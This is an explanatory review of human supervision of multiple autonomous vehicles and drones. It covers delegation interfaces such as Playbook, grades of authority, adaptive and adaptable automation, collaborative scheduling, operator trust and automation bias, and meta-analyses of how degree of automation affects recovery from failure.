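The play required four places, which the operator could mark on a map: the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. Choosing the play and these places took five selections, and Miller reports that as few as five could produce a workable plan for several aircraft.

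The operator could then press "Finish Plan" to hand over the rest, or open any part of the play and adjust it. For the flight in, the operator might choose between flying in formation and flying dispersed, limit the altitude after take-off, or pick particular aircraft. The menus offered only options that were feasible at the time.

Next, the planning software checked the instructions and filled in any details the operator had not specified. If the target was too far for the aircraft's fuel, the software reported that it could not find a plan within the constraints. Otherwise it broke the mission into actions that the aircraft's control software could perform.

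In the full design, the aircraft then carry out the plan while another program makes small adjustments. The planner keeps checking whether the plan can still succeed and alerts the operator if, for example, a headwind has made the target unreachable. The early version only planned missions before take-off. Commanding aircraft in flight is harder because the software must account for what has already happened. If an aircraft is already circling when the operator calls a play, the planner has to leave out the take-off.

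Others have since used this approach for larger groups. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes a military swarm in which the operator orders a whole tactic, and software assigns robots to it and coordinates them.

### One mission at three depths

An operator could order the overflight of the bridge with one command, order each of its four steps separately, or specify every waypoint on the way there. Suppose the mission takes 20 minutes and each command takes 20 seconds, including the time to remember what the drone is doing. If the route has ten waypoints, ten commands replace the single command to fly to the bridge, so the operator gives 13 in all.

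The last two columns of the table show how many drones one operator could direct while staying busy at most 70 per cent of the time. The first of these includes only the time spent on commands, and the second adds one minute per mission for judging the pictures.

| What the operator specifies | Commands | Time spent on commands | Drones, counting commands only | Drones, with a minute for pictures |
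|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole mission | 1 | 20 seconds | 42 | 10 |
| The four steps | 4 | 80 seconds | 10 | 6 |
| Every waypoint to the bridge | 13 | 260 seconds | 3 | 2 |

If we count only the commands, the operator can direct 14 times as many drones with the single play as with waypoints. Including the minute spent on pictures reduces this to five times as many, and checking the plan before take-off would reduce it further.

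Operators can also give detailed instructions more efficiently. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes a control mode that the US Air Force's research laboratory tested, in which the operator uses the stick and throttle to bend a line on the map instead of steering the drone, and the drone then follows the line. People typically needed less than a minute to draw a complex path. Ruff and Calhoun put the reduction in attention at 90 per cent, but this is a projection because they compared the drawing time with an estimate of the flight time.

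### When brief instructions cost more

A brief instruction saves time only if the agent usually makes acceptable choices. Miller acknowledges that delegating to a poorly trained or badly matched subordinate can cause more work than it saves.

The bridge mission shows where this point lies. Suppose that in a share p of missions the planner makes a choice that the operator has to correct, and that each correction takes five minutes, or 300 seconds. The average time that a single command costs the operator, in seconds, is then

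Time = 20 + 300 × p

If the planner makes such a choice in one mission out of ten, the average is 50 seconds, still less than the 80 seconds for four commands. At one in five, the two times are equal. Above that, the operator would save time by commanding the four steps separately, assuming the more detailed instructions never need correcting. But average time is the wrong measure if the operator cannot correct the mistake afterwards, as with a crash. More detailed instructions may then be worth the extra time even when mistakes are rare.

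The operator could also review the plan before the drone leaves. Miller notes that reviewing or negotiating a plan takes even longer than giving detailed instructions, but it helps the operator understand better what the agent will do and may produce a better result. Review makes most sense for a new kind of mission, since the operator can use what they learn the next time they call the play.

Agents with wide authority are harder to predict partly because every brief instruction relies on unstated assumptions. A football captain who calls a Hail Mary does not have to tell the players not to bring guns. The players already know the rules of the game and of their society, whereas a machine has only the rules its designers gave it. For example, designers might program a drone to return to a set point if it loses the radio link and to raise an alert when it has just enough fuel to get home.

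Such rules make instructions shorter, but they can surprise an operator who has forgotten them. If the bridge drone loses the radio link and turns back, the operator may mistake this precaution for a fault. Miller suggests that the software should warn the operator before starting a play that will bring a drone down to its fuel limit. Spelling out everything would not solve the problem, because the operator would in effect be programming the drone and would have to foresee every contingency.

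### Limits on authority

An operator can hand over a large task and still keep the important decisions. Miller proposes seven grades of authority for the agent. At the first, the agent has full authority and does not have to report what it did. At the second, it acts and reports. At the third, it acts unless the operator overrides it, and at the fourth, it acts only with approval. At the fifth, it recommends a course of action. At the sixth, the operator makes the plan and the agent only criticises it or suggests improvements. At the seventh, the agent has no authority.

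These grades resemble the older levels of automation, but the operator can set them separately for each part of a mission. In one of Miller's examples, a single overflight has four of these grades.

| Part of the mission | Authority | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Getting airborne | Approval | Proposes a launch plan and waits for the operator's consent |
| Flying to the target | Full | Chooses a route and flies it without having to report |
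| Photographing the target | Recommend | Suggests how to take the pictures and leaves the decision to the operator |
| Withdrawing | Inform | Leaves on its own and reports what it did |

The operator also limits the resources an agent may use. An army unit's software might be free to use the unit's own drone but need permission to use one that belongs to the whole battalion. For the travel assistant, the limit might be a sum of money, above which the traveller must approve the purchase.

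Defaults can spare the operator from setting every grade of authority by hand. A standing rule that a person must approve any release of weapons would cap the agent's authority for that step in every play. Other limits follow from what people can physically do. If nobody can inspect individual flight control commands in a system, the software needs the authority to issue them on its own.

Some evidence counts against mixing many grades of automation. In an experiment that Ruff and Calhoun summarise, participants assigned new tasks to drones and then rerouted the drones to carry them out. The experimenters set each job to either low or high automation. Participants completed both jobs faster when the settings were similar than when one was low and the other high.

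A follow-up with a heavier workload again favoured similar settings, but also found signs of mode errors, in which people act on a false belief about how the automation is set. Ruff and Calhoun warn that such confusion could cancel out the benefits of fine adjustments. With four grades in each overflight, an operator with 12 drones would have to remember 48 settings. However, the participants in these experiments did not choose the settings, and people may find it easier to remember limits they have set themselves.

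### Testing plays against other interfaces

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments that tested a simple version of Playbook in a game called RoboFlag. Each participant supervised up to eight simulated robots that tried to capture the flag of an opposing team of the same size. Participants could call plays, set waypoints or do both, depending on the experiment and the interface.

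In the first experiment, where the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence, participants with the delegation interface won more often and finished sooner. In the second, participants performed best when they could use both plays and waypoints, although their workload rose slightly. This result supports Miller and Parasuraman's central claim that operators should be able to choose how much detail to give.

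The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract the commands could be and in whether the participant could assign a play to one robot or to several. The flexible interfaces gave better results than the restricted ones with four robots but not with eight, possibly because participants with eight robots had no time left to decide which kind of command to use. If so, an operator with many agents may do better with a few well-chosen commands than with a wide choice.

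A later Air Force design called FLEX-IT let operators switch between flying a drone by hand, giving it intermediate commands and calling a play by voice. Nineteen drone operators gave it favourable ratings and comments after seeing storyboards and a demonstration. Pilots and video gamers later used a version for several drones in 90-minute sessions. They found it promising but thought it needed to be more flexible and easier to use. These opinions do not show that anyone could supervise more drones with FLEX-IT.

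### Who changes the division of work

Playbook is an example of adaptable automation, in which the operator chooses how much to hand over and can change this while working. In adaptive automation, the system changes the division of tasks on its own. It might take over a task when the operator's performance drops, a critical event occurs, or signals such as heart rate or pupil size suggest that the operator is overloaded.

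The case for adaptive automation is that deciding what to delegate is itself work, and an overloaded operator has the least time for it. The case for adaptable automation is that operators who divide the work themselves know how it is divided, can take account of things the system cannot measure, and keep the authority that goes with their responsibility.

According to *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025), Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues suggested in 2012 that automatic rebalancing might be more effective because adaptable automation can add to the operator's workload. Ten years later, Calhoun argued for giving priority to adaptable automation instead, and noted that studies of adaptive automation outnumbered those of adaptable automation by about ten to one.

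Ruff and Calhoun report several tests of adaptive automation in a simulation of drone control. The system tracked each participant's performance on five kinds of task and raised or lowered the automation of one of them, image analysis. Participants did better at this and other tasks than with fixed automation, and they preferred the adaptive version. But the system raised the level more often than it lowered it, because people perform better with more help and their scores rarely showed that they could manage with less. The researchers changed the thresholds so that the level would fall more easily, and image analysis was still faster and more accurate than with fixed automation.

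Another experiment raised doubts about the reason for the improvement. The level of automation changed in response to performance for one group of participants and at times unrelated to performance for the other, yet the two groups performed about equally well. Adaptive automation may therefore help simply because any change keeps people alert. But with only 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, and the level changed significantly more often in the first group.

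When the laboratory compared adaptive and adaptable automation, neither was clearly better. Participants who could set the automation level for image analysis themselves were slightly better at noticing changes in a separate task, perhaps because managing the automation kept them engaged. But they took slightly longer to analyse the images. Highly extraverted participants tended to choose management by exception, while less extraverted participants tended to choose management by consent.

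Other comparisons have had different results. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, had people monitor gauges, manage resources and keep a moving target aligned. In one experiment, the participants' brain waves determined when the computer took over the alignment task, and in the other the participants decided. Those who decided for themselves managed the resources less well and reported a higher workload.

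Stress may change the result. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) cites experiments by Sauer and colleagues in which people under high stress worked more actively and felt more confident when they controlled the automation themselves. Automation that reacted to their performance sometimes increased their fatigue and anxiety. Johnson also combined the results of 35 studies and found that flexible automation moderately improved performance and lowered workload compared with fixed automation or manual control. But these averages combine automation adjusted by the system with automation adjusted by the operator, so they cannot show which is better.

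A factory experiment illustrates the trade-off with a physical robot. In *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production*, 27 people assembled gearboxes with a robot arm. In one group, the robot adjusted its speed to how close the person was; in another, people changed its speed with buttons; and in the third, its speed was constant. The group with automatic adjustment worked fastest and was more absorbed in the task. The group with buttons felt more autonomous but found the work more demanding. The groups were small, and nobody supervised more than one robot.

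A compromise is to let the system suggest a change and the operator accept or refuse it. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested this with 24 US Army aviators in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2025). Each aviator completed four sessions of a demanding multitasking exercise while a computer model estimated their workload. In two sessions the automation took over a task by itself, and in the other two the aviator could accept or refuse the change. When they had the choice, the aviators understood the situation better, trusted the automation more appropriately and spent less time checking tasks it was already handling.

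The experiment also varied whether the display explained the state of the automation and the reasons for its actions. The explanations lowered the aviators' understanding of the situation and raised their workload, which the researchers had expected them to reduce. Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary changes with a simple display, and explanations only on demand or in particular phases of a flight.

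Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that more information about the automation helped people use it accurately, but letting them choose how much to see brought no further improvement. The aviators had only one set of tasks to manage. An operator with a dozen agents would have to answer suggestions about each one, and every answer would take time away from the other agents.

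## Handing over planning and scheduling

A program called a planner can combine suggestions about a dozen agents into one schedule, so that the operator doesn't have to answer a separate suggestion about each agent. Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, defines scheduling as making a plan that divides tasks among a team of vehicles and sets a time for each task. Somebody also has to choose the routes, which determine how long a vehicle takes to reach a task, and decide when new circumstances justify a new plan.

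These decisions affect one another. Suppose four drones have to check ten houses in a flooded town for people who need rescue. The drone nearest the school may be the only one with a heat-sensing camera, which would be more useful on a wooded street across town. If it goes to the school first, it may have to recharge before it reaches the street, and another drone would then have to take over part of its list.

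### The number of possible schedules

In the simplest version, a schedule is an ordered list of houses for each drone. The first house can go to any of the four drones. The second can go to any of the three idle drones, or before or after the first house on the busy drone's list, which makes five places. Each further house has one more possible place than the last, so ten houses give

4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 × 9 × 10 × 11 × 12 × 13 = 1,037,836,800

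| Drones | Houses | Possible schedules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 24 |
| 3 | 5 | 2,520 |
| 4 | 10 | about 1 billion |
| 4 | 11 | about 14.5 billion |

An operator who looked at one schedule a second, day and night, would need 33 years to see all the schedules for ten houses, so people use rules of thumb, such as sending the nearest drone. The resulting schedule may be good, but the operator cannot tell how much better another would have been.

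A planner also reduces the number of decisions the operator makes. To schedule by hand, the operator has to choose a drone and a place on its list for each of the ten houses. That is 20 choices, many of which have to be revised if a drone breaks down. With a planner, the operator might give the school and the hospital high priority, leave the other priorities unchanged and approve the result. That would take three decisions, even with eight drones.

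### A planner shared among the vehicles

Cummings, How and colleagues studied a planner of this kind in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*. In their decentralized planner, each vehicle carries its own planning computer, and the vehicles agree on a schedule by exchanging messages. In the simulated mission, one operator supervised two unarmed drones, an armed drone and an unmanned boat. The task was to find moving targets on land and water, track them and destroy the hostile ones.

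| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which tasks belong in the plan | Planner proposes, operator approves or changes |
| Which vehicle does each task, and when | Vehicles |
| Which route to take | Vehicles |
| Where to search | Vehicles, but the operator can add areas |
| Whether a target is hostile | Operator |
| Whether to fire | Operator |
| When to refuel | Vehicles |

The vehicles divide the tasks by a kind of auction. Each vehicle calculates how much a task would add to the score of its own plan and sends that number to the others as a bid. The highest bidder gets the task.

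Suppose drone A is at the start of a ten-kilometre road and drone B is at the end. Three houses stand at kilometres 2, 4 and 9. Both drones fly one kilometre a minute, and each house is worth 20 points minus the number of minutes until a drone reaches it.

| House | A's bid | B's bid | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilometre 2 | 18 | 12 | A |
| Kilometre 4 | 16 | 14 | A |
| Kilometre 9 | 11 | 19 | B |

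Neither drone needs the other's position or route, because the bids contain all the information needed to divide the tasks. As long as messages can reach every vehicle, the auction ends with no task on two lists. The resulting schedule may not be the best possible, but in the experiment the planner could divide ten tasks among four vehicles in less than a second. The vehicles can also swap tasks without input from the operator, and they can continue with the approved tasks if they lose the link to the operator.

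A vehicle with time to spare can look for new targets. The planner divides the map into cells and stores the probability that each one contains an undiscovered target. If the probability for a cell is 40 per cent and the vehicle sees three-quarters of that cell without finding anything, the planner lowers it to 40 × (1 − 0.75) = 10 per cent. Because targets move, the planner also gradually shifts probability between neighbouring cells.

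The vehicle then takes the path most likely to reveal a target, but it plans only four waypoints ahead. If it could fly in eight directions from each waypoint, it would have 8⁴ = 4,096 paths to compare. Planning eight waypoints ahead would mean comparing almost 17 million. The four-waypoint limit can keep a vehicle searching nearby while a distant corner of the map remains unexplored. The operator can correct this by marking the corner as a search task, which then enters the auction.

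When the planner finds a schedule with a predicted score at least 10 per cent above the current one, a button on the operator's screen turns green. Pressing it opens a display that represents each schedule as a shape. The more area the vehicles will search and the more tasks they will do, the more colour fills the shape. The operator can drag in a task that the planner left out and see how the schedule changes. If more important tasks take precedence, or there is not enough time or fuel, the task pops out again. The operator then accepts the proposal, accepts the modified version or keeps the current schedule.

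### What the operators added

Cummings and colleagues tested whether people improved the planner's plans by comparing nine operators with one who accepted every proposal at once and never added a search area on their own initiative. The nine responded to the planner's prompts but changed about a third of its proposals.

| Measure | Difference the nine operators made |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with a prompt every 30 or 45 seconds, no significant difference with one every two minutes |
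| Targets found | More than 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% |
| Time that targets were tracked | No measurable difference |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

The operators were better than the planner at judging where to search and when to return to an area. Tracking requires quick calculations of where each target is heading and which vehicle can reach it. The planner kept track of targets 79 to 99 per cent of the time without help, and it kept the armed drone close to each hostile target until the operator gave the order to fire, so there was little for a person to improve.

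The nine operators were busy 44 per cent of the time on average, not counting time spent only watching. This is well below the 70 per cent limit, so they might have managed more vehicles, although nobody tested this.

These gains are probably larger than an average operator would achieve. They come from only the nine of 31 participants who followed the instructions to work with the planner, and those nine performed significantly better than the other 22. The nine also changed schedules and added search areas, while the obedient operator did neither, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. The added search areas may explain much of the improvement, since the planner's main weakness was its short horizon.

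### How often to propose a new plan

*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) uses data from the same 31 people to examine how often a planner should prompt the operator. The planner could usually produce a theoretically better schedule every ten seconds, but the experimenters held these schedules back so that a prompt came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Each participant completed a ten-minute session at each interval.

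If comparing two schedules takes 15 seconds, prompts every 30 seconds take up half of the operator's time, prompts every 45 seconds a third, and prompts every 120 seconds an eighth. The operator has to identify targets, answer messages and approve weapons in the remaining time.

Rapid replanning raised the operators' workload and lowered system performance. Operators could also ignore the prompts or open the schedule display without one. Of the 22 who did not consistently follow the prompts, some responded occasionally and others largely ignored them. Cummings and colleagues concluded that operators who ignored the prompts and chose to replan rapidly increased their own workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

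Operators followed a prompt if they looked at the new schedule, whether or not they accepted it. The best operators looked when the planner prompted them, but they rejected or changed about a third of the schedules they saw.

It is less certain that following the prompts caused the better results, because participants chose whether to follow them. The nine who did played video games more than average, and none had military experience. Participants with negative attitudes towards drones tended to perform poorly. Gamers may have been quicker at using the display, in which case ordering everyone to follow the prompts would help less than the comparison suggests.

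Some operators may have ignored the planner because it frustrated them. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), about 35 per cent of participants reported frustration with the planner in surveys after the sessions. Operators also generally could not wait the full two minutes between plans, possibly because they were bored.

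A longer interval also delays new tasks, because the vehicles receive them only after the operator approves a schedule. With prompts every two minutes, a newly found target may wait almost that long to be scheduled. Meanwhile, the vehicles have more spare time to search, which is probably why the obedient operator's vehicles covered more ground as the interval grew. The best interval therefore depends on whether the mission needs wide coverage or a quick response to each discovery.

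Clare and colleagues then let 29 people set the interval between prompts themselves, anywhere from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off. Each person completed three 15-minute sessions, with the interval initially set to 30, 45 or 120 seconds. People changed the setting in 62 per cent of the sessions but tended to stay close to the initial value. The median of their average settings was 30 seconds in the sessions that started at 30, 45 in those that started at 45, and 93 in those that started at 120.

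With the dial, workload no longer differed significantly between the three kinds of session, so people seem to have used it to keep their workload comfortable. But the dial did not improve performance overall. People still found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time in the sessions that started at 30 seconds, and they destroyed the most hostile targets in the sessions that started at 45 seconds.

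It is unclear why the starting value mattered so much. On average, people opened the schedule display about equally often whatever the starting value, and the settings they chose did not correlate with any measure of performance. The practical lesson for designers is to choose the starting value carefully, even if operators can change it.

### Approving actions or approving the whole plan

The operators of the decentralized planner worked under management by consent, since no new schedule took effect without their approval.

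Ruff and colleagues compared management by consent with management by exception, using operators who supervised up to four simulated drones. The operators performed better and had better situation awareness under management by consent. A plausible reason is that operators who must approve an action have to look at it first, whereas those who can let the time limit pass may stop checking.

This advantage may not last as the number of vehicles grows. Suppose each drone proposes an action every two minutes and the operator needs 20 seconds to judge it. Four drones keep the operator busy 67 per cent of the time, just below the 70 per cent limit. Five take up 83 per cent of the operator's time, and six take up all of it.

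Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) report in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* that management by exception did best on several measures in the small MAUVE experiment, but it also led drones to mistakenly destroy friendly targets more often.

A designer can choose between the two by comparing the cost of waiting with the cost of an uncorrected mistake. Suppose one in ten proposed routes is wrong, a wrong route wastes five minutes of flight, and the operator misses half of the wrong ones. Under management by exception, each proposal then wastes on average

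0.1 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.25 minutes

If a drone under management by consent waits a full minute for approval, management by exception is the better choice for routes. It would be a poor choice for launching missiles, because saving time doesn't make up for hitting the wrong target, as American Patriot missile batteries did in 2003 when they shot down friendly aircraft.

The time spent on consent also depends on what the operator approves. An operator who takes 30 seconds to judge one schedule for the whole team every two minutes spends 25 per cent of the time doing so. That share stays the same as the team grows, provided the display keeps the comparison simple. With many vehicles, a bad assignment inside an acceptable schedule probably becomes harder to spot, so part of the time saved comes from checking less.

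Waiting for approval also does less harm when the operator is approving a schedule, because the vehicles can keep following the old one, which the operator has already approved and which may be only slightly worse. This makes management by consent practical for larger teams, as long as the situation does not change so fast that the old schedule becomes useless or dangerous.

### What the objective function leaves out

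A planner compares schedules using an objective function, a formula that scores each schedule. The decentralized planner's original formula rewarded the number of tasks scheduled, weighted by priority, and favoured vehicles that could move quickly from one task to the next. The planner cannot take into account anything the formula omits, however fast it calculates.

Suppose the planner for the flooded town gives 3 points for a high-priority building and 2 for a medium one. In the next half hour, the drones can check either three medium-priority houses, for 6 points, or the high-priority school and one medium-priority house, for 5. The planner chooses the three houses. An operator who has just heard that the water is rising fast at the school can raise its value to 5 points. The schedule with the school then scores 7, and the planner switches to it.

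This works because the formula already contains a number for priority. The operator may also want to keep one drone near the dam in case the dam breaks. If the designers did not include a reward for readiness, the planner will treat that drone as idle and send it to a house. The operator then has to invent a task at the dam to keep the drone there. In a later experiment with the same planner, one participant complained, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

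*Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues) describes a scheduler that Howe and colleagues built for the US Air Force's satellite control network. Requests often exceeded the network's capacity, so the scheduler recommended schedules that broke some constraints. A person chose among them, corrected mistakes and made room for emergencies. Howe and colleagues argued that a designer could hardly write down the person's whole objective function beforehand, because people do not simply add up separate factors and because the computer lacks some of the information they use.

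Hanson and colleagues observed a related difficulty among operators who scheduled several drones with a computer's help. The operators thought about the mission's general aims rather than scores, and wanted to know why the planner recommended what it did. The Playbook lets operators state such aims by calling a play, but Clare and colleagues think a set of prepared plays may be too limited for missions that change unexpectedly.

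Designers can also let the operator change the objective function during the mission. Clare and colleagues tested this with three groups of ten people. One group had a fixed function. The second could choose one of five goals at a time: covering area, carrying out the operator's search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets or saving fuel. The third could choose any combination of the five. A chosen goal counted 20 times as much as one that was not chosen, except that destroying hostile targets counted for nothing unless the operator chose it.

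Each person completed a 20-minute mission with constant orders and another in which the orders changed every five minutes. Over the whole mission, the three groups did not differ significantly in area searched, targets found and tracked, or hostile targets destroyed. But the group that could combine goals answered questions about the mission more accurately than the other two. It also did better than the group with the fixed function at updating the status of unknown targets when new intelligence arrived.

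The group limited to one goal at a time did best when the orders had one main goal. In the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the orders were to find as many targets as possible, it found more than either of the other groups. But a planner told to maximise coverage stopped tracking the targets it had already found, so operators in this group had to keep switching goals. They changed the objective function an average of 28 times per mission, compared with 12 for those who could combine goals.

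Three of the ten people in the single-goal group also destroyed a hostile target when their orders forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. Clare and colleagues suggest that the frequent switching increased the chance of error, but they could not rule out inexperience or poor training. The difference is a reason for designers to be cautious, but groups of ten are too small to measure the risk.

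Operators who could combine goals gave themselves the highest ratings for performance and confidence, although their measured performance was no better. Favourable ratings are therefore weak evidence that an adjustable planner produces better schedules. The evidence that it improves situation awareness is stronger, and the extra controls did not make operators significantly busier.

Even in new designs, people are expected to set the goals. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) proposes a way to manage several uncrewed aircraft from a fighter cockpit and regards people as essential for defining objectives and setting priorities.

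### When human corrections make a plan worse

A person can improve a plan by adding information the planner lacks, such as a good guess about where a target is hiding. Corrections are less likely to help when the person tries to redo the planner's calculations, as some participants in MAUVE did.

Whether a correction makes a plan worse can also depend on who judges the plan. Forest and colleagues asked six people to plan drone missions in advance and told them to hit the most valuable targets in the least time. By those two measures, the best plans came from an interface that did not let people change the objective function. Participants later said they had also considered other things, such as how much risk was acceptable, so the plans that scored worse may have been better by the participants' own standards. In a real mission, the operator and the commander would need to agree on the criteria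 before anyone could say whether the operator had improved the plan.

People also differ in how well they work with a planner. In Scott and colleagues' experiments on vehicle routing, human intervention led to better routes, but some people were much more successful at it than others. A team that adopts a planner therefore cannot assume every operator will produce the average gain.

Trust is one source of these differences. Clare argues that operators who trust a planner too little may spend too much time adjusting schedules, while those who trust it too much may accept a poor schedule without looking for evidence against it. Both errors are hard to notice because the operator sees the schedule but not the assumptions behind it. For example, a drone that seems to be wasting time may be saving fuel for a later task, or the planner may have failed to account for something.

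To test whether the result could be changed, Clare had participants read a passage before the mission that encouraged either more or less trust in the planner. People who often played video games tended to trust it too much, and among them, those encouraged to trust it less performed 10 per cent better than those encouraged to trust it more. In the earlier experiment, gamers had done well partly because they were willing to look at the planner's proposals. Operators therefore need to trust the planner enough to look at its proposals but still doubt it enough to change them.

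## What the operator loses: awareness, checking and recovery from failure

An operator has to know the work well enough to recognize a planner's mistakes. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation causes operators to gradually lose this knowledge. Later researchers have tried to measure the loss but still disagree about how much it affects professionals.

### Bainbridge's ironies

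Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, where computers hold temperatures and flows at their targets. A designer who regards people as unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator is then left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and has to take over when the automatic control fails.

Bainbridge's example of a manual skill is changing a plant's level of output. An experienced operator does this smoothly in a few actions, while a beginner overshoots, overcorrects and sends the output swinging around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer run the plant may handle it like a beginner. If the output starts to swing, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was too strong. Taking over also calls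 for more skill than usual, because something has probably already gone wrong by then.

Operators' knowledge of the process also fades. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had learned their skills under manual control, and that later generations would lack them.

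Even a skilled operator needs to know the plant's current state. Some manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how the plant was running. An operator who has to take over in an emergency does not have that time.

This can cancel out the benefit of a more reliable agent. The submersibles in the earlier example ran for nine minutes and then needed one minute of attention, which gave a fan-out of 10. Suppose a better model runs for 90 minutes, but the operator has by then lost track of it and needs 15 minutes to understand the situation and put it right:

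Fan-out = 90 / 15 + 1 = 7

Each vehicle runs ten times as long without help, yet one person can direct fewer of them.

Operators who only have to watch the automation still have trouble staying attentive. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is faulty. Some plants made operators write a log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

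Checking the computer's decisions is harder still. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If the designer installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, the operator's judgment is also a poor check on its decisions.

### From less checking to slow recovery

Operators often begin to lose awareness when they sensibly shift their attention to other tasks. An operator who no longer has to steer, for example, looks at the heading less often. When one person directs many agents, the automation is meant to allow this shift, so that the operator can give the other vehicles the attention that one no longer needs.

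Suppose the operator checks the submersibles in turn, spending 20 seconds on each. With three submersibles, the operator sees each one once a minute, and a fault that raises no alarm goes unseen for 30 seconds on average. With 12, the operator sees each one every four minutes, and the average delay is two minutes. At each look, the operator also has to remember what the vehicle was doing four minutes earlier and work out what has changed since.

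Operators look most at the vehicles they expect to have trouble rather than checking them in strict order, so a vehicle that has never failed gets the least attention. Researchers call this decline in monitoring "complacency". It is closely related to automation bias, which means accepting what the machine recommends or does without checking it adequately. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which the operator misses a problem because the machine did not point it out, and errors of commission, in which the operator follows wrong advice.

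Training does not remove automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes from a case study that interface design contributes to the bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

Operators may also not realise what they have lost. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a study at Macquarie University in Australia. Drivers using automation recognised hazards more slowly than those driving by hand, but overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond. An operator's confidence is therefore weak evidence that they could safely direct another agent.

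### Eighteen experiments combined

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier experiments, on whether these losses grow with the degree of automation. They expected more automation to improve routine performance but worsen performance after a failure. They called this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

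The 18 experiments measured different things in different units, and few reported the size of their effects, so the team worked with rankings. For each experiment, it ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual control at the bottom. It then ranked the same conditions by performance and treated two of them as tied unless they differed significantly. Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. Without ties, the formula is

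tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose an experiment compares three collision aids, and pilots do worst with the least automated aid and best with the middle one. If the aids are ranked by automation and by pilot performance, two of the three pairs are in the same order in both rankings and one is reversed, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. Full agreement gives 1 and a complete reversal gives −1. The team averaged the results of all experiments that measured the same thing.

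| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance on the same task after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by the operator | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved routine work in 12 of the 16 experiments, so that benefit is well supported. The drawbacks are less consistent. With more automation, performance after a failure fell in five of the nine experiments. Situation awareness fell in five of the eleven, did not change in four and rose in two. The average effect on situation awareness was only just statistically significant, and the workload result narrowly missed significance.

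These numbers measure how consistently performance rose or fell, but not by how much, and a designer needs to know both. Suppose a higher degree of automation saves ten minutes of work per shift, but each failure takes 40 minutes longer to fix. The automation saves time overall if it fails less than once in four shifts, but time is the wrong measure if a failure can kill people.

Onnasch and colleagues then looked for the point at which the loss increases most. Six of the experiments compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that helps to choose an action. In these six, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The team's explanation is that people who choose an action themselves have to think about the situation, so they remember it better. For example, a pilot whose display marks the most likely threat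 still has to decide whether to climb or turn, while a pilot who is simply told to climb can obey without knowing where the other aircraft is.

The team therefore recommended that operators keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from failure is a serious concern. The reasoning is plausible, but the figure of −0.90 is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, a co-author of the meta-analysis, had worked on both.

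### Professional crews in a nuclear simulator

Most of the experiments used students, so Jamieson and Skraaning tested the lumberjack effect on professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), licensed crews worked in a simulator of a whole nuclear plant. A computer system helped them carry out written operating procedures at one of four degrees of automation. While the crew tested the pressure relief system, a valve stuck open. The crew had to notice this and close another valve to prevent a loss of coolant, and the fault mattered again when further problems followed.

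Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The crews did not handle the fault any worse with more automation, and their workload did not change as predicted.

Jamieson and Skraaning's slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe other studies in similar simulators. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. However, most participants were engineers working alone, so they were not typical of a control room crew. In another, the automation took a reactor from a cold start to half power and called on the operators when something failed. Using test scores, expert observers and recordings, the researchers picked out 17 of 144 cases in which operators had probably lost awareness of the process. After examining these cases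 closely, they concluded that performance had not fallen as expected.

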